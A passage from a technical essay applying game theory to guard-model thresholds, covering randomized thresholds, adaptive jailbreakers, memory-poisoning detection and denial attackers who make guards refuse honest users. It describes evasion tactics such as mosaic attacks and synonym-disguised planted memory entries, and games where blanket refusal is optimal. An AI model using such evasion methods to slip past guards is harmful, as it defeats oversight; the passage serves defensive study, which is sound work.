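An operator who looks only at recent traffic keeps switching thresholds in this game. Suppose that all recent attacks were weak. The operator adopts the lax threshold because its loss against weak attacks is 5, compared with 7 for the strict one. The attackers then switch to strong attacks, which raises the loss to 11. The operator responds by adopting the strict threshold, which lowers the loss to 3. The attackers then return to weak attacks, the loss rises to 7, and the lax threshold looks better again. If the four stages last equally long, the operator's average loss is 6.5.

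An operator who thinks one step ahead could commit to the strict threshold and accept the weak attacks, for a loss of 7. Always using the lax threshold would result in a loss of 11.

The operator loses even less by committing to a mixture of the two thresholds. Let $q$ be the probability of using the strict threshold. Attackers then gain $10(1-q) - 2q = 10 - 12q$ on average from a strong attack, and 4 from a weak attack under either threshold. These payoffs are equal when $q$ is one half. At that mixture, the operator loses an average of 2 to false positives and 4 to the weak attack, for a total of 6. This is 1 less than the loss from always being strict, because the attackers choose the weak attack even though the guard is lax half the time.

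If the operator is strict exactly half the time, attackers gain equally from the weak and strong attacks, and the operator's total loss is 6 if they send the weak one. To avoid relying on that choice, the operator can be strict 51 percent of the time. Attackers then gain only 3.88 from a strong attack, so they prefer the weak one, and the operator's loss is 6.02.

If the operator can't commit, the half-and-half mix is still part of the Nash equilibrium, but the attackers must mix too. If they sent only weak attacks, the operator could save 1 by using the lax threshold every time, and the attackers would expect this. Both thresholds must cost the same for the operator to have no reason to switch. Let $p$ be the share of strong attacks. The lax threshold costs $5 + 6p$ and the strict one costs $7 - 4p$, which are equal when $p$ is 0.2. So 20 percent of attacks are strong at the Nash equilibrium,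 and the operator's expected cost is 6.2, which is 0.2 more than if it could make a believable promise.

Van Binsbergen and Marx describe the same effect in the *inspection game*, a textbook example in which a firm decides whether to check on a worker and the worker decides whether to shirk. At the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks some of the time. If the firm can commit in advance to inspecting very slightly more often than at equilibrium, the worker never shirks.

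The reduction in loss from mixing thresholds also depends on attackers not knowing which threshold is in force when they attack. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which models intrusions into a network, separates the case where the attacker sees the defender's actual configuration from the case where the attacker knows only the probabilities. In the strict-or-lax game, an attacker who could see the threshold would send a strong attack whenever it was lax and a weak one whenever it was strict. A half-and-half mix would then give an average loss of 9, which is worse than always being strict. If an operator drew a threshold only once a week, attackers might well know it by the second day.

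The operator can be strict less often when attackers lose more by being caught. If a caught attacker lost nothing, the operator would have to be strict 60 percent of the time, with a total loss of 6.2. If a caught attacker lost 20, being strict 20 percent of the time would be enough, and the operator's loss would fall to 5.4. Jailbreakers who lose only a free account are closer to the first case. Even in that case, varying the threshold works better than the best fixed threshold, as long as attackers can't try again.

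### The same game on a whole ROC curve

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) analyze this game for a detector with a full range of thresholds in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. In their running example, an attacker tries to guess passwords on a server. Guessing faster is more valuable to the attacker but easier to detect. The defender chooses how many login attempts per second trigger an inspection, and a low limit produces many false alarms from people who have forgotten their passwords.

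Both players choose a threshold. The defender's choice, $t_d$, is the one that the detector uses. The attacker's choice, $t_a$, stands for the strongest attack that a detector set at $t_a$ would miss. The attack therefore passes if $t_d \ge t_a$, and otherwise the detector catches it. The attacker's payoff is

$$u_a(t_d, t_a) = \begin{cases} r_a(t_a) & \text{if } t_d \ge t_a \\ -p_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

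where $r_a$ is the reward, which never falls as the attack gets stronger, and $p_a$ is the penalty for being caught. The attacker can also stay away and get zero.

The defender's payoff has two parts because Lisý and colleagues assume that some attackers don't adapt. These background attackers behave the same way whatever the threshold is, so the ROC curve describes them correctly. Together with false positives, they cost the defender

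$$c_b(t) = \mathrm{FPR}(t)\, C_{FP} + \bigl(1 - \mathrm{TPR}(t)\bigr)\, C_{FN}(t)$$

Here FPR is the share of harmless events that the detector flags, and TPR is the share of background attacks that it catches. Rational attackers add a cost of $c_r(t_a) = A_r\, C_{FN}(t_a)$ if they get through, where $A_r$ is the number of rational attackers for each background attacker. The defender's payoff is

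$$u_d(t_d, t_a) = \begin{cases} -c_b(t_d) - c_r(t_a) & \text{if } t_d \ge t_a \\ -c_b(t_d) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The strict-or-lax game is a version of this with two thresholds, whose background costs are 3 and 1.

#### Why dents in the curve need different treatment

Real ROC curves often have dents, and the standard textbook repair is to switch at random between two thresholds. Suppose a detector catches 50 percent of attacks when it flags 10 percent of harmless events, 55 percent when it flags 20 percent, and 90 percent when it flags 30 percent. The usual argument is that nobody should use the middle setting, because an operator who switches at random between the outer two, half the time each, also flags 20 percent of harmless events but catches 70 percent of attacks. Researchers therefore often treat ROC curves as if they had no dents.

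Lisý and colleagues point out that this works only if the attacks stay the same. A rational attacker facing the middle threshold sends an attack that just passes it. Against the random mix, the attacker generally sends either the strongest attack that the laxer threshold misses or the strongest one that the stricter threshold misses. Suppose these attacks do damage of 20 and 4, the one suited to the middle threshold does damage of 6, and an attacker who gets caught loses nothing. Against the mix, the attacker will send the strong attack, which passes half the time and does 10 in damage on average. The mix therefore lets rational attackers do more damage than the middle threshold does, even though it catches more background attackers.

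So randomising can lower or raise the operator's losses, depending on which thresholds the operator uses and how often it uses each. To work out the effect, the operator needs to know both the ROC curve and what attacks of each strength are worth.

#### Why the best mix may need infinitely many thresholds

The strict-or-lax game had only two thresholds. Lisý and colleagues prove that when the defender can choose from a continuous range, the best mix sometimes uses infinitely many. In their example, thresholds run from 0 to 1, and a threshold of 0 flags everything. The background cost falls steadily from 1 at a threshold of 0 to 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5, and then rises again. An attack of strength $t$ earns $1 + t$ if it passes, and an attacker who gets caught loses 1. Rational attackers would do so much damage that the defender wants to deter them all.

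Let $D(t)$ be the probability that the detector catches an attack of strength $t$. Attacking doesn't pay if $(1 - D(t))(1 + t) - D(t) \le 0$, which rearranges to

$$D(t) \ge \frac{1 + t}{2 + t}$$

The right side is 0.5 for the weakest attacks and rises smoothly to 0.6 at a strength of 0.5. The most efficient deterrent has a catch rate that matches it exactly. The defender flags everything 50 percent of the time, uses the threshold of 0.5 40 percent of the time, and spreads the other 10 percent over all the thresholds in between. If the mix has a gap between two thresholds, the defender is catching some attacks more often than necessary and can do slightly better by adding a threshold inside the gap.

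The reduction in cost is small, however. In this example, the cost is about 0.777 with the perfect mix, 0.8 with only the thresholds 0 and 0.5, and about 0.789 with 0.25 added. Lisý and colleagues prove in general that a finite list of thresholds can come as close to the optimum as the defender likes. About 120 thresholds keep the worst-case error under 5 percent if the background cost is a convex curve, as it seemed to be in their data.

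#### What randomising saved

Lisý and colleagues calculated equilibria for detectors from a real intrusion detection system, including one for password cracking and one for certain Skype traffic. The ROC curves were real, but the researchers chose the payoffs. They assumed equal numbers of rational and background attackers, a reward that grew in proportion to the attack's strength up to 10, and a penalty of 2.

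For those two detectors, committing to a random mix reduced the defender's losses by over 10 percent compared with the best fixed threshold. Taking rational attackers into account when choosing the fixed threshold made little difference. Most of the benefit came from randomising, which led attackers to use less than half the strength they used against the best fixed threshold.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 34 other ROC curves. Compared with the best fixed threshold, a committed mix saved between 5 and 20 percent, and 15 percent on average. Without commitment, at the Nash equilibrium, the savings were between 0.5 and 14 percent, and 9 percent on average. As in the strict-or-lax game, they were smaller mainly because the attackers randomise too. Two thresholds were enough for a substantial saving. With two thresholds and a penalty of 5 or more, the defender could use the stricter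 one often enough that rational attackers gave up.

These percentages come from network detectors with assumed costs, so they are not a forecast for guard models. The mixes of thresholds might also be hard to accept. In one that Lisý and colleagues describe, the defender uses the threshold with the lowest background cost 54 percent of the time, but 13.5 percent of the time uses one that flags nearly 80 percent of harmless events. In intrusion detection, this gives analysts many extra alarms to review. For about one-seventh of the time, a guard model that did the same would refuse most of its honest users.

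### Thresholds on what the attacker gains

Lisý and colleagues assumed that the defender would use thresholds. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender use any rule for which inputs to flag, and prove that thresholds are enough. In their game, the defender sees an input $v$, which may combine many features, such as an account's number of followers and posts. With 20 possible inputs, there are over a million possible rules.

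The input comes from an attacker with probability $p$ and otherwise from a normal user, who picks inputs according to a known distribution $P_N$. The attacker receives

$$U^A = R(v) - c_d \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ flagged}]$$

where $R(v)$ is the reward from the attack, $c_d$ is the cost of detection, and the last factor is 1 if the defender flags the input and 0 if not. The defender receives

$$U^D = -U^A - \frac{1-p}{p}\, c_{fa} \sum_{v'} P_N(v') \cdot \mathbf{1}[v' \text{ flagged}]$$

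so the defender loses what the attacker gains and also pays $c_{fa}$ for each false alarm.

Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only thresholds on $R(v)$, which flag every input that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. Every Nash equilibrium of the full game has a counterpart that uses only these thresholds and gives both players the same payoffs. With 20 possible inputs, the defender has at most 21 rules to choose from instead of about a million.

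The proof has three steps. First, both players' payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of flagging each input. Second, among inputs that normal users also send, this probability never falls at equilibrium as the attacker's reward rises. If a more rewarding attack were less likely to be flagged, no attacker would use the less rewarding one, so the defender would stop flagging it to avoid false alarms. Third, the defender can produce any such pattern by mixing thresholds, because a more rewarding attack exceeds at least as many of the thresholds in the mix.

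The defender must flag attacks with higher rewards more often, so that every attack in use has the same expected payoff for the attacker. Suppose the attacker's penalty for being detected, $c_d$, is 20, and two of these attacks have rewards of 6 and 10. The defender must flag the second more often by (10 − 6)/20, or 20 percentage points. In general, the defender uses each threshold in the middle of the mix with a probability equal to the increase in reward at that point divided by $c_d$.

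The theorem's threshold applies to how much an attacker would gain from a request, whereas a guard model's threshold usually applies to how likely the request is to be harmful. Ding and colleagues' severity score comes closer to measuring gain, though a severe request can still be of little use to its sender.

#### Attackers who imitate normal users

The attacker's side of the equilibrium is less intuitive. For any input that the defender flags some of the time but not always, the attacker's probability of sending it is

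$$\alpha_v = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\, P_N(v)$$

So among these inputs, the attacker sends each one in proportion to how often normal users send it. This is because the defender randomises over an input only if flagging it and passing it lead to the same expected loss. Flagging avoids a loss of $c_d$ when the sender is an attacker and causes a loss of $c_{fa}$ when the sender is a normal user, and these balance on average only if the attacker sends the input at the frequency in the formula.

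The ratio $\alpha_v / P_N(v)$ is the likelihood ratio from the analysis without adaptive attackers. In that analysis, the ratio rose with the score, and the best threshold was the score at which it passed a certain value. Adaptive attackers hold the ratio at that value across a range of inputs, so a defender can't learn anything useful within that range by studying which inputs recent attackers chose.

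Attackers imitate only the normal requests that would be more rewarding as attacks. If an attacker uses an input that no normal user ever sends, the defender can always flag it without wrongly refusing a normal user. Strange-looking jailbreaks, such as those full of random characters, seem to be inputs of this kind.

#### Does a jailbreaker gain anything after detection?

In this game the attacker keeps the reward even when the defender flags the input. Dritsoula and colleagues defend this assumption for fake news and for malicious apps, which may make money or steal data before the app store removes them. They say it fails for spam, because the recipient never sees a filtered message.

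A guard that blocks requests before the main model answers is like a spam filter, in that a jailbreaker whose request is blocked gets nothing. The assumption fits better where detection comes late, for example when an operator reviews conversations overnight and closes accounts after the attackers already have their answers. A guard that stops a reply partway through, like the one Na built, falls in between because the attacker keeps the part that has already appeared.

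For guards that block in advance, the payoffs that Lisý and colleagues use are more realistic. So are those in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019), where the attacker gains only if the defender misses the attack, and incurs a penalty for the disguise it chooses. That game also has equilibria in mixed strategies. The defender judges a series of observations at once, and both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the series gets longer. This would help an operator who judged accounts by many messages rather than one, but the result assumes that attackers can't imitate normal users perfectly.

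The main lessons of Dritsoula and colleagues' game seem to hold under the changed payoffs. Suppose an attacker gains $R$ if an attack passes, loses $c$ if the guard blocks it, and gains $u$ from some safe alternative. The attacker is indifferent when the probability of blocking is $(R-u)/(R+c)$, which still rises with the reward $R$. In the strict-or-lax game, this is $(10-4)/(10+2)$, or one half. Attackers no longer imitate normal users exactly, because the operator now loses more by missing a more damaging request. To keep the operator undecided, attackers have to send such requests more rarely than normal users do.

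### Games written for language models

Researchers have recently proposed several game-theoretic models of jailbreaking. All of them penalise the defender for harmful answers, but many include no penalty for refusing an honest user.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a jailbreak as a conversation in which the attacker sees each reply before writing the next prompt. Their defence, the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might continue and blocks the dangerous paths in advance. The defender gets −1 if the conversation ends in a jailbreak and 0 if it ends safely or with a block, so a defender that blocked every prompt would get the best possible payoff.

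*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes *self-play* training, in which one model learns both to attack and to defend. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means the model did what the attacker wanted and 1 means it refused or steered the conversation somewhere safe. The game is zero-sum, so a higher score raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's. A refusal therefore earns the defender the highest reward, and this score gives it no incentive to answer usefully instead.

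*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) is a less clear case. It presents a zero-sum game in which a reward model rates each reply between −1 and 1, and proves that a defender at Nash equilibrium gets a reward of at least 0, which the paper counts as safe, for any prompt. It also notes that reward models of this kind usually rate helpfulness as well as harm, so an unnecessary refusal might lose some reward. But the proof guarantees only a reward of at least 0, which a polite refusal could presumably get.

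*MAGIC* (2026) criticises this theorem for another reason. An average reward of at least 0 allows some unsafe replies if better ones make up for them. *MAGIC* instead has the defender move after seeing the attack, and proves that every reply is safe at equilibrium. A guard with a random threshold could not meet this standard. In the strict-or-lax game, the operator accepts every weak attack, and would let half of any strong attacks through, to refuse fewer honest users.

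Leaving out the losses from false refusals also removes the reason to randomise. In the strict-or-lax game, always being strict then gives a loss of 4, and no mix does better. If the operator could also block everything, the loss would be zero.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove this last point for self-play games in general. If refusing is always safe and only safety counts, a defender that refuses every request is playing optimally. They propose measuring helpfulness separately and looking for the most helpful defender among those that never fail. This penalizes refusals, but only after the defender has eliminated every harmful outcome. It in effect treats a missed attack as infinitely worse than a false positive, and few operators could run a guard that way.

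La Malfa and colleagues also show how demanding that standard is by studying *mosaic attacks*, which split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Every request may score far below the threshold. If the same request can complete a harmful task in one conversation and help an honest user in another, a guard that sees only the current request has to refuse both or risk letting the harmful task through. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, because the revealing one may have come earlier. Their solution is a running summary of the conversation that keeps whatever matters for safety, though an exact summary may need an impractically large memory.

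Other games penalize refusals directly. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the defender should answer harmless requests directly and helpfully, and respond to harmful ones with safe information on a related subject. The attacker and defender have separate rewards, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) is the closest work to the games about thresholds. It concerns AI agents that store information between sessions. An attacker plants a false entry in the agent's memory, and a detector rejects entries that score above a threshold. The defender commits first, and the defender's loss is the share of the victim's queries that retrieve a planted entry plus $\lambda$ times the false positive rate. Here $\lambda$ plays the same role as the cost of a false positive in the earlier formulas. Gowda considers only fixed thresholds and doesn't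 ask whether a random one would do better.

Gowda also tests whether evading a detector makes an attack weaker. To work, a planted entry has to resemble the victim's queries closely enough for the agent to retrieve it, and the detector checks for this resemblance. Gowda proves that if an attacker gradually shifts the entry's numerical representation to lower its suspicion score, the agent also becomes less likely to retrieve it. But real attackers change words, and replacing words with synonyms got entries past the detector with almost no loss of effectiveness. When a disguise weakens an attack this little, a random threshold no longer gives attackers a reason to choose a weaker one, because the disguised strong attack passes even at the strict setting.

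## What changes when a second attacker wants the guard to refuse?

For more than twenty years, researchers have modelled detectors that face evasion attackers, but few have added a denial attacker, who wants honest users refused. In the threshold games so far, harmless requests reach the guard unchanged. A denial attacker changes those requests, so the share that the guard blocks depends on the attacker as well as on the operator's threshold.

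Two of the most detailed threshold games don't even allow for two evasion attackers with different aims. Dritsoula and colleagues warn that a second type of strategic attacker would change their game considerably, and that they could no longer reduce it to a matrix game, a table of payoffs with a row for each attack and a column for each classifier. Lisý and colleagues treat all rational attackers as one player because they assume that everyone faces the same rewards and penalties, and they leave other cases to future work. *Game Theoretic Optimization of Detecting Malicious Behavior*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University, does model several types of attacker, using data from a telephone company's fraud detector. It also lets the operator cap the rate of false alarms, but all its attackers are trying to avoid detection.

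### Several attackers who all want to get through

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) solved the problem of several evasion attackers in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. They modeled it as a *Bayesian game*, in which the operator doesn't know which type of attacker it faces but knows how common each type is. An attacker of type $i$ gains $R_i(v)$ if the guard misses request $v$ and loses $c_i(v)$ if the guard blocks it. Unlike in the earlier game, which Loiseau also worked on, attackers don't keep their reward after detection, so the model suits guards that block requests in advance. The operator loses whatever the attackers gain and takes a further loss for each false positive.

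In the solution, the operator decides how much each type of attacker may gain on average, which is $G_i$ for type $i$. The guard then has to block each request often enough that no type can gain more than its limit by sending it. The lowest probability that achieves this is

$$\pi_G(v) = \max_i \frac{R_i(v) - G_i}{R_i(v) + c_i(v)}$$

or zero if that is negative.

The fraction has the same form as the blocking probability that made a single attacker indifferent between a request and a safe alternative. Suppose a request would earn one attacker 10 and another 6 if the guard allowed it, and either would lose 2 if the guard blocked it. The operator wants to hold each attacker's expected payoff to at most 4. Blocking the request a quarter of the time would be enough for the attacker who gains 6, but the guard has to block it half the time to limit the one who gains 10.

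The operator chooses the limits that minimise the attackers' total gains plus the losses from false positives. The guard then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and blocks every request for which $\pi_G(v)$ is at least that number. So a random threshold is still enough with many types of attacker, but it applies to a probability calculated from the attackers' payoffs rather than to a harm score.

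Roussillon and Loiseau also found that one type of attacker can benefit from the presence of another. In a simulation, attackers chose a number from 0 to 100. One type preferred high numbers and the other low ones, while normal users mostly chose numbers near 20. When half of the attackers preferred low numbers, those who preferred high ones could use more rewarding attacks than when they were the only type, because the defender had less reason to look for them. They benefited partly because there were fewer of them, since the total share of attackers stayed at 20 percent.

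A denial attacker fits into this model only if it doesn't adapt. In the model, attackers write their own harmful requests, and normal users' requests follow a fixed distribution. If a denial attacker plants the same text in a prompt template whatever the guard does, users' requests still follow a fixed distribution, and the operator can use a distribution that includes the altered requests. Roussillon and Loiseau similarly suggest accounting for harmful traffic from attackers who don't adapt by adding it to the loss from false alarms.

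An adaptive denial attacker would have to be a type that gains when the guard blocks its request. For such a type, $R_i(v) + c_i(v)$ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality behind the formula. The formula no longer works because holding this attacker to its limit requires a maximum probability of blocking rather than a minimum. The model also lets a denial attacker choose a request that the guard always blocks, whereas real denial attackers start with someone else's harmless request and can make only limited changes to it.

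### One attacker who causes both errors

*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) limits how much an attacker can change. One example is a camera's fingerprint, the traces that link a photograph to the camera that took it. A forger may want to remove one camera's fingerprint and add another's. The paper also mentions network intrusion detectors, which some attackers try to evade and others flood with synthetic traffic.

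In their game, a source produces a sequence of $n$ symbols, each drawn independently. The source is either harmless, with symbol frequencies $P_0$, or harmful, with frequencies $P_1$. The attacker knows which source produced the sequence and can alter it. The changes may average at most $\Delta_0$ per symbol in a harmless sequence and $\Delta_1$ in a harmful one. The defender knows these limits but sees only the altered sequence, and uses how often each symbol occurs to decide whether the source is harmful. Neither player knows what strategy the other has chosen.

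For a guard model, the sequence could be an account's last few hundred messages, each marked as ordinary or suspicious. Real messages depend on one another, so the independence assumption is unrealistic.

Tondi and colleagues solve two versions of the game. In the Neyman-Pearson version, the defender must keep the probability of a false positive below $e^{-n\lambda}$ even under the worst permitted attack, and then minimises false negatives. In the Bayesian version, the defender minimises the weighted sum $P_{FN} + e^{an} P_{FP}$, where a larger $a$ gives false positives more weight.

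#### The best attack and the best defence

The best attack is the same in both versions and doesn't depend on the defence. The attacker picks at random from every permitted combination of changes, such as turning 40 suspicious symbols into ordinary ones, and applies it at random positions. With two kinds of symbol and a sequence of 1,000, there are at most about a million combinations, so the attacker has at least about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the most damaging one. The number of combinations grows much more slowly with the length of the sequence than the error probabilities shrink, so choosing at random doesn't affect how fast those probabilities shrink.

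The attacker doesn't need to know $P_0$ or $P_1$. If the two limits are equal, it also doesn't need to know whether the sequence is harmless. But the attack is optimal only in that no other attack makes errors shrink more slowly as sequences get longer. A jailbreaker who wants one good answer today probably wouldn't use a method that might find the best disguise only once in a million tries.

The defence allows for tampering. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(P_X \,\|\, P_0)$, which is zero if the frequencies $P_X$ match those of the harmless source and grows as that source becomes less likely to produce them. For an altered sequence with frequencies $P_Y$, the defender looks for the most innocent original that the attacker could have started from:

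$$\tilde{D}_{\Delta}(P_Y, P) = \min_{P_X \text{ within } \Delta \text{ of } P_Y} D(P_X \,\|\, P)$$

In the Neyman-Pearson version, the defender blocks the sequence if $\tilde{D}_{\Delta_0}(P_Y, P_0)$ is at least $\lambda$, and almost never otherwise. It thus gives the sender the benefit of the doubt whenever a denial attack could explain the suspicious symbols. This strategy is the best one in the long run whatever the attacker does. In the Bayesian version, the defender also calculates how easily a disguised harmful sequence could have produced the same frequencies, and blocks if

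$$\tilde{D}_{\Delta_0}(P_Y, P_0) - \tilde{D}_{\Delta_1}(P_Y, P_1) > a$$

This rule is the best response to the attack described above, but other attacks might call for a different one.

#### How fast the errors shrink

At the Neyman-Pearson equilibrium, the probability of a false negative shrinks roughly as $e^{-n\varepsilon}$, where the error exponent $\varepsilon$ is

$$\varepsilon_{FN} = \min_{P_Y:\ \tilde{D}_{\Delta_0}(P_Y, P_0) \le \lambda} \tilde{D}_{\Delta_1}(P_Y, P_1)$$

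The minimum covers all the frequencies that the defender lets through, and the attacker benefits from whichever of them a harmful sequence can reach most easily. In the Bayesian version, the whole weighted loss shrinks with the exponent

$$\min_{P_Y} \max\left\{\tilde{D}_{\Delta_1}(P_Y, P_1),\ \tilde{D}_{\Delta_0}(P_Y, P_0) - a\right\}$$

Tondi and colleagues prove a simpler form of the Neyman-Pearson result for cases where the measure of change obeys the ordinary rules of distance. The exponent is then the same as if the defender faced only an evasion attacker whose per-symbol allowance was $\Delta_0 + \Delta_1$, the denial attacker's allowance plus the evasion attacker's own. This holds even if nobody tampers with a harmless sequence, because the defender has to tolerate whatever a denial attack could produce.

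Suppose that 10 percent of messages from harmless accounts look suspicious, compared with 50 percent from harmful ones, and that an attacker can change how 10 percent of an account's messages look. The best possible exponent for false negatives is 0.37 without attacks, 0.19 with evasion alone, and 0.08 if the operator must also allow for denial. To make misses equally rare, an operator who must allow for both attacks would need about four and a half times as many messages as one who faces no attacks, and more than twice as many as one who faces only evasion.

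With enough tampering, even an endless sequence doesn't let the defender reliably tell two sources apart. The *earth mover's distance* between the sources is the smallest average change per symbol that turns one source's frequencies into the other's. If this distance is at most the attackers' combined allowance, $\Delta_0 + \Delta_1$, the defender can't make both kinds of error shrink exponentially, and Tondi and colleagues call the sources indistinguishable. In the example the distance is 0.4. If evasion attackers can make 25 percent of messages look ordinary and denial attackers can make 15 percent look suspicious, both kinds of account end up with 25 percent suspicious messages. Allowances of 5 and 35 percent would also make the accounts indistinguishable, because only the sum matters.

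### One attacker or two

Tondi and colleagues' attacker wants both kinds of error. The operator of a guard model is more likely to face a jailbreaker and a saboteur acting independently. In this game, those two behave just like one attacker who wants both errors, as long as changes to harmful and harmless sequences have separate limits. Changes to harmful sequences affect only false negatives, and changes to harmless ones affect only false positives.

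The two cases differ once attacks take resources and the operator responds to them. An attacker with both aims might run a denial campaign just to get the threshold raised, and then send jailbreaks. Kloft and Laskov give an example of this pattern, in which attackers flood a detector with junk until its operator turns it off. A separate denial attacker has no such motive, because a higher threshold makes its next attack harder. It would presumably put fewer resources into denial.

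Separate attackers can also respond differently to the same countermeasure. Closing accounts may deter jailbreakers, but it doesn't affect a saboteur who plants text on web pages. An operator may therefore deter one attacker but have to tolerate the other, an outcome that a model with a single combined attacker can't represent.

### Two attacks on the same scores

The earlier example with bell-shaped scores shows how the two attacks combine. It is an illustration, and real attacks may move a guard's scores by much more or less. As before, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 4, with a standard deviation of 1 and equal weighted costs. Suppose that evasion attackers can lower every harmful request's score by up to $e$, and denial attackers can raise every harmless request's score by up to $d$. If both use their full shift, the means become $d$ and $4 - e$. As long as $d + e$ is less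 than 4, the best threshold is halfway between them:

$$t^* = 2 + \frac{d - e}{2}$$

At this threshold, both error rates equal the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $(4 - d - e)/2$.

| Evasion shift | Denial shift | Best threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
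| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |

When both attackers shift scores by 1, the best threshold is the same as when nobody attacks, but errors are seven times as common. The best threshold depends on the difference between the two shifts, and the error rate depends on their sum, as in Tondi and colleagues' result. An operator therefore can't use how far the best threshold has moved to judge how heavily a guard is being attacked.

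Each kind of attacker also makes the other more successful. When only evasion attackers are present, the operator lowers the threshold to 1.5, and they get 6.7 percent of their requests through. Once denial attackers appear and the operator returns to 2, the evasion attackers get 15.9 percent through without doing anything new. Denial attackers benefit too if the threshold is still at 1.5 when they arrive, because the guard then blocks 30.9 percent of harmless requests, almost twice as many as it would at 2.

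When the two shifts add up to 4, harmless and harmful requests have the same distribution of scores. At any threshold, the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of harmful ones missed then add up to 100 percent, so the operator could do equally well by always allowing or always blocking. If the shifts add up to more than 4, harmless requests score higher on average than harmful ones, and any threshold does worse than giving every request the same verdict.

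*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) proves that when the two shifts are equal and each is less than half the gap between the means, no other rule based on the score beats the midpoint threshold. Once each shift reaches half the gap, no rule beats giving every request the same verdict. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) also uses attacks that move each group a constant amount towards the other, and proves that they are the most damaging attacks for distributions like these.

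#### When one error costs more

When both attackers shift scores by the same amount, the best threshold stays the same only if the two errors have equal weighted costs. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds that equal shifts have the same effect as moving the mean scores for harmful and harmless requests closer together. Closer means make the scores weaker evidence, so the operator should move the threshold further towards avoiding the error with the higher weighted cost.

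Suppose false positives carry ten times the weight of missed harms. Without attacks, the best threshold is about 2.58, and the guard misses 7.7 percent of harmful requests. If evasion attackers shift scores by 1, the best threshold falls to about 2.27, and they get 23 percent of their requests through. If denial attackers then also shift scores by 1, the best threshold rises to about 3.15. The guard still blocks only 1.6 percent of harmless requests, but it now misses 56 percent of harmful ones. An operator who mainly wants to avoid annoying honest users would protect them quite well, but evasion attackers would benefit most.

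#### Why a random threshold doesn't help here

In this example, lowering a harmful request's score never makes the guard more likely to block it, and raising a harmless request's score never makes the guard less likely to block it. Both attackers therefore use their full shift against every threshold and every mix of thresholds. Because mixing thresholds doesn't change the attackers' behaviour, the loss from a mix is the average of the losses from its thresholds.

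With both shifts at 1, for example, the two error rates add up to 32 percent at a threshold of 2. Switching at random between thresholds of 1 and 3, with equal probability, raises the sum to 52 percent. Randomising helped in the strict-or-lax game because it made attackers choose the weaker attack, but here they can disguise a request without penalty, so they have no such choice to make. Tondi and colleagues' Bayesian defence is also deterministic.

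### A few victims among many users

A denial attacker can rarely affect every harmless request. Suppose there is no evasion and the denial attacker affects 1 percent of harmless requests, raising their scores by 3. The attacker might do this by planting text in one company's shared documents. At a threshold of 2, the guard blocks 84 percent of the attacked requests, but its overall false positive rate rises only from 2.3 to 3.1 percent.

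The guard would block about 309 of every 10,000 harmless requests instead of 228. An operator might well attribute the increase to a change in what people are asking. But if all the attacked requests come from one company's staff, the AI system has practically stopped working for them. Huang and colleagues' poisoned guard had a similar gap between law questions and everything else.

An operator who minimises average loss would hardly respond to this attack. The best threshold rises only from 2 to about 2.01, because the victims make up such a small share of traffic. Protecting them with the threshold alone would require a much larger change:

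| Threshold | All harmless requests blocked | Attacked harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 84% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 16% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 84% |

The threshold of 5 corresponds to the guarantee in Tondi and colleagues' Neyman-Pearson game, where the defender limits the false positive rate under the worst permitted attack. Here it holds the false positive rate to 2.3 percent even for attacked users, but the guard misses 84 percent of harmful requests.

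Neither target seems right for most operators. Targeting the average rate gives the victims almost no weight, while targeting the worst-case rate gives up most of the guard's protection for the sake of 1 percent of requests. The average also falls when the saboteur reaches fewer people, even though each victim suffers just as much. An operator would be more likely to notice such an attack by checking false positive rates for separate groups of users, or the blocked requests themselves. In this example, the saboteur altered more than a quarter of the harmless requests that the guard blocks.

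### The strict-or-lax game with denial attacks

Now suppose that, in the strict-or-lax game, denial attackers have altered some honest users' requests so that they score between the two thresholds. The strict threshold blocks these requests and the lax one lets them through. Let $F$ be the extra loss to the operator whenever the threshold is strict. The jailbreakers' payoffs stay the same. With $F = 4$, an invented figure like the others in this game, the operator's losses are:

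| | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lax threshold | 11 | 5 |
| Strict threshold | 7 | 11 |

The operator loses 11 whether it is always lax, in which case jailbreakers send strong attacks, or always strict, in which case they send weak ones. Being strict half the time still makes jailbreakers indifferent between the two attacks, because denial doesn't change what they gain. If they then send the weak attack, the operator's loss averages $(5 + 11)/2 = 8$. As before, the operator can ensure that they send the weak attack by being strict slightly more than half the time, at a loss of about 8.06.

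In general, the committed mix gives a loss of $6 + F/2$. Always using the lax threshold gives a loss of 11 whatever $F$ is, so the mix is better when $F$ is below 10. Above 10, the operator does best never to use the strict threshold.

An operator who can't commit gives it up sooner. At the Nash equilibrium, the two thresholds must give the same expected loss. If $p$ is the share of strong attacks, this means

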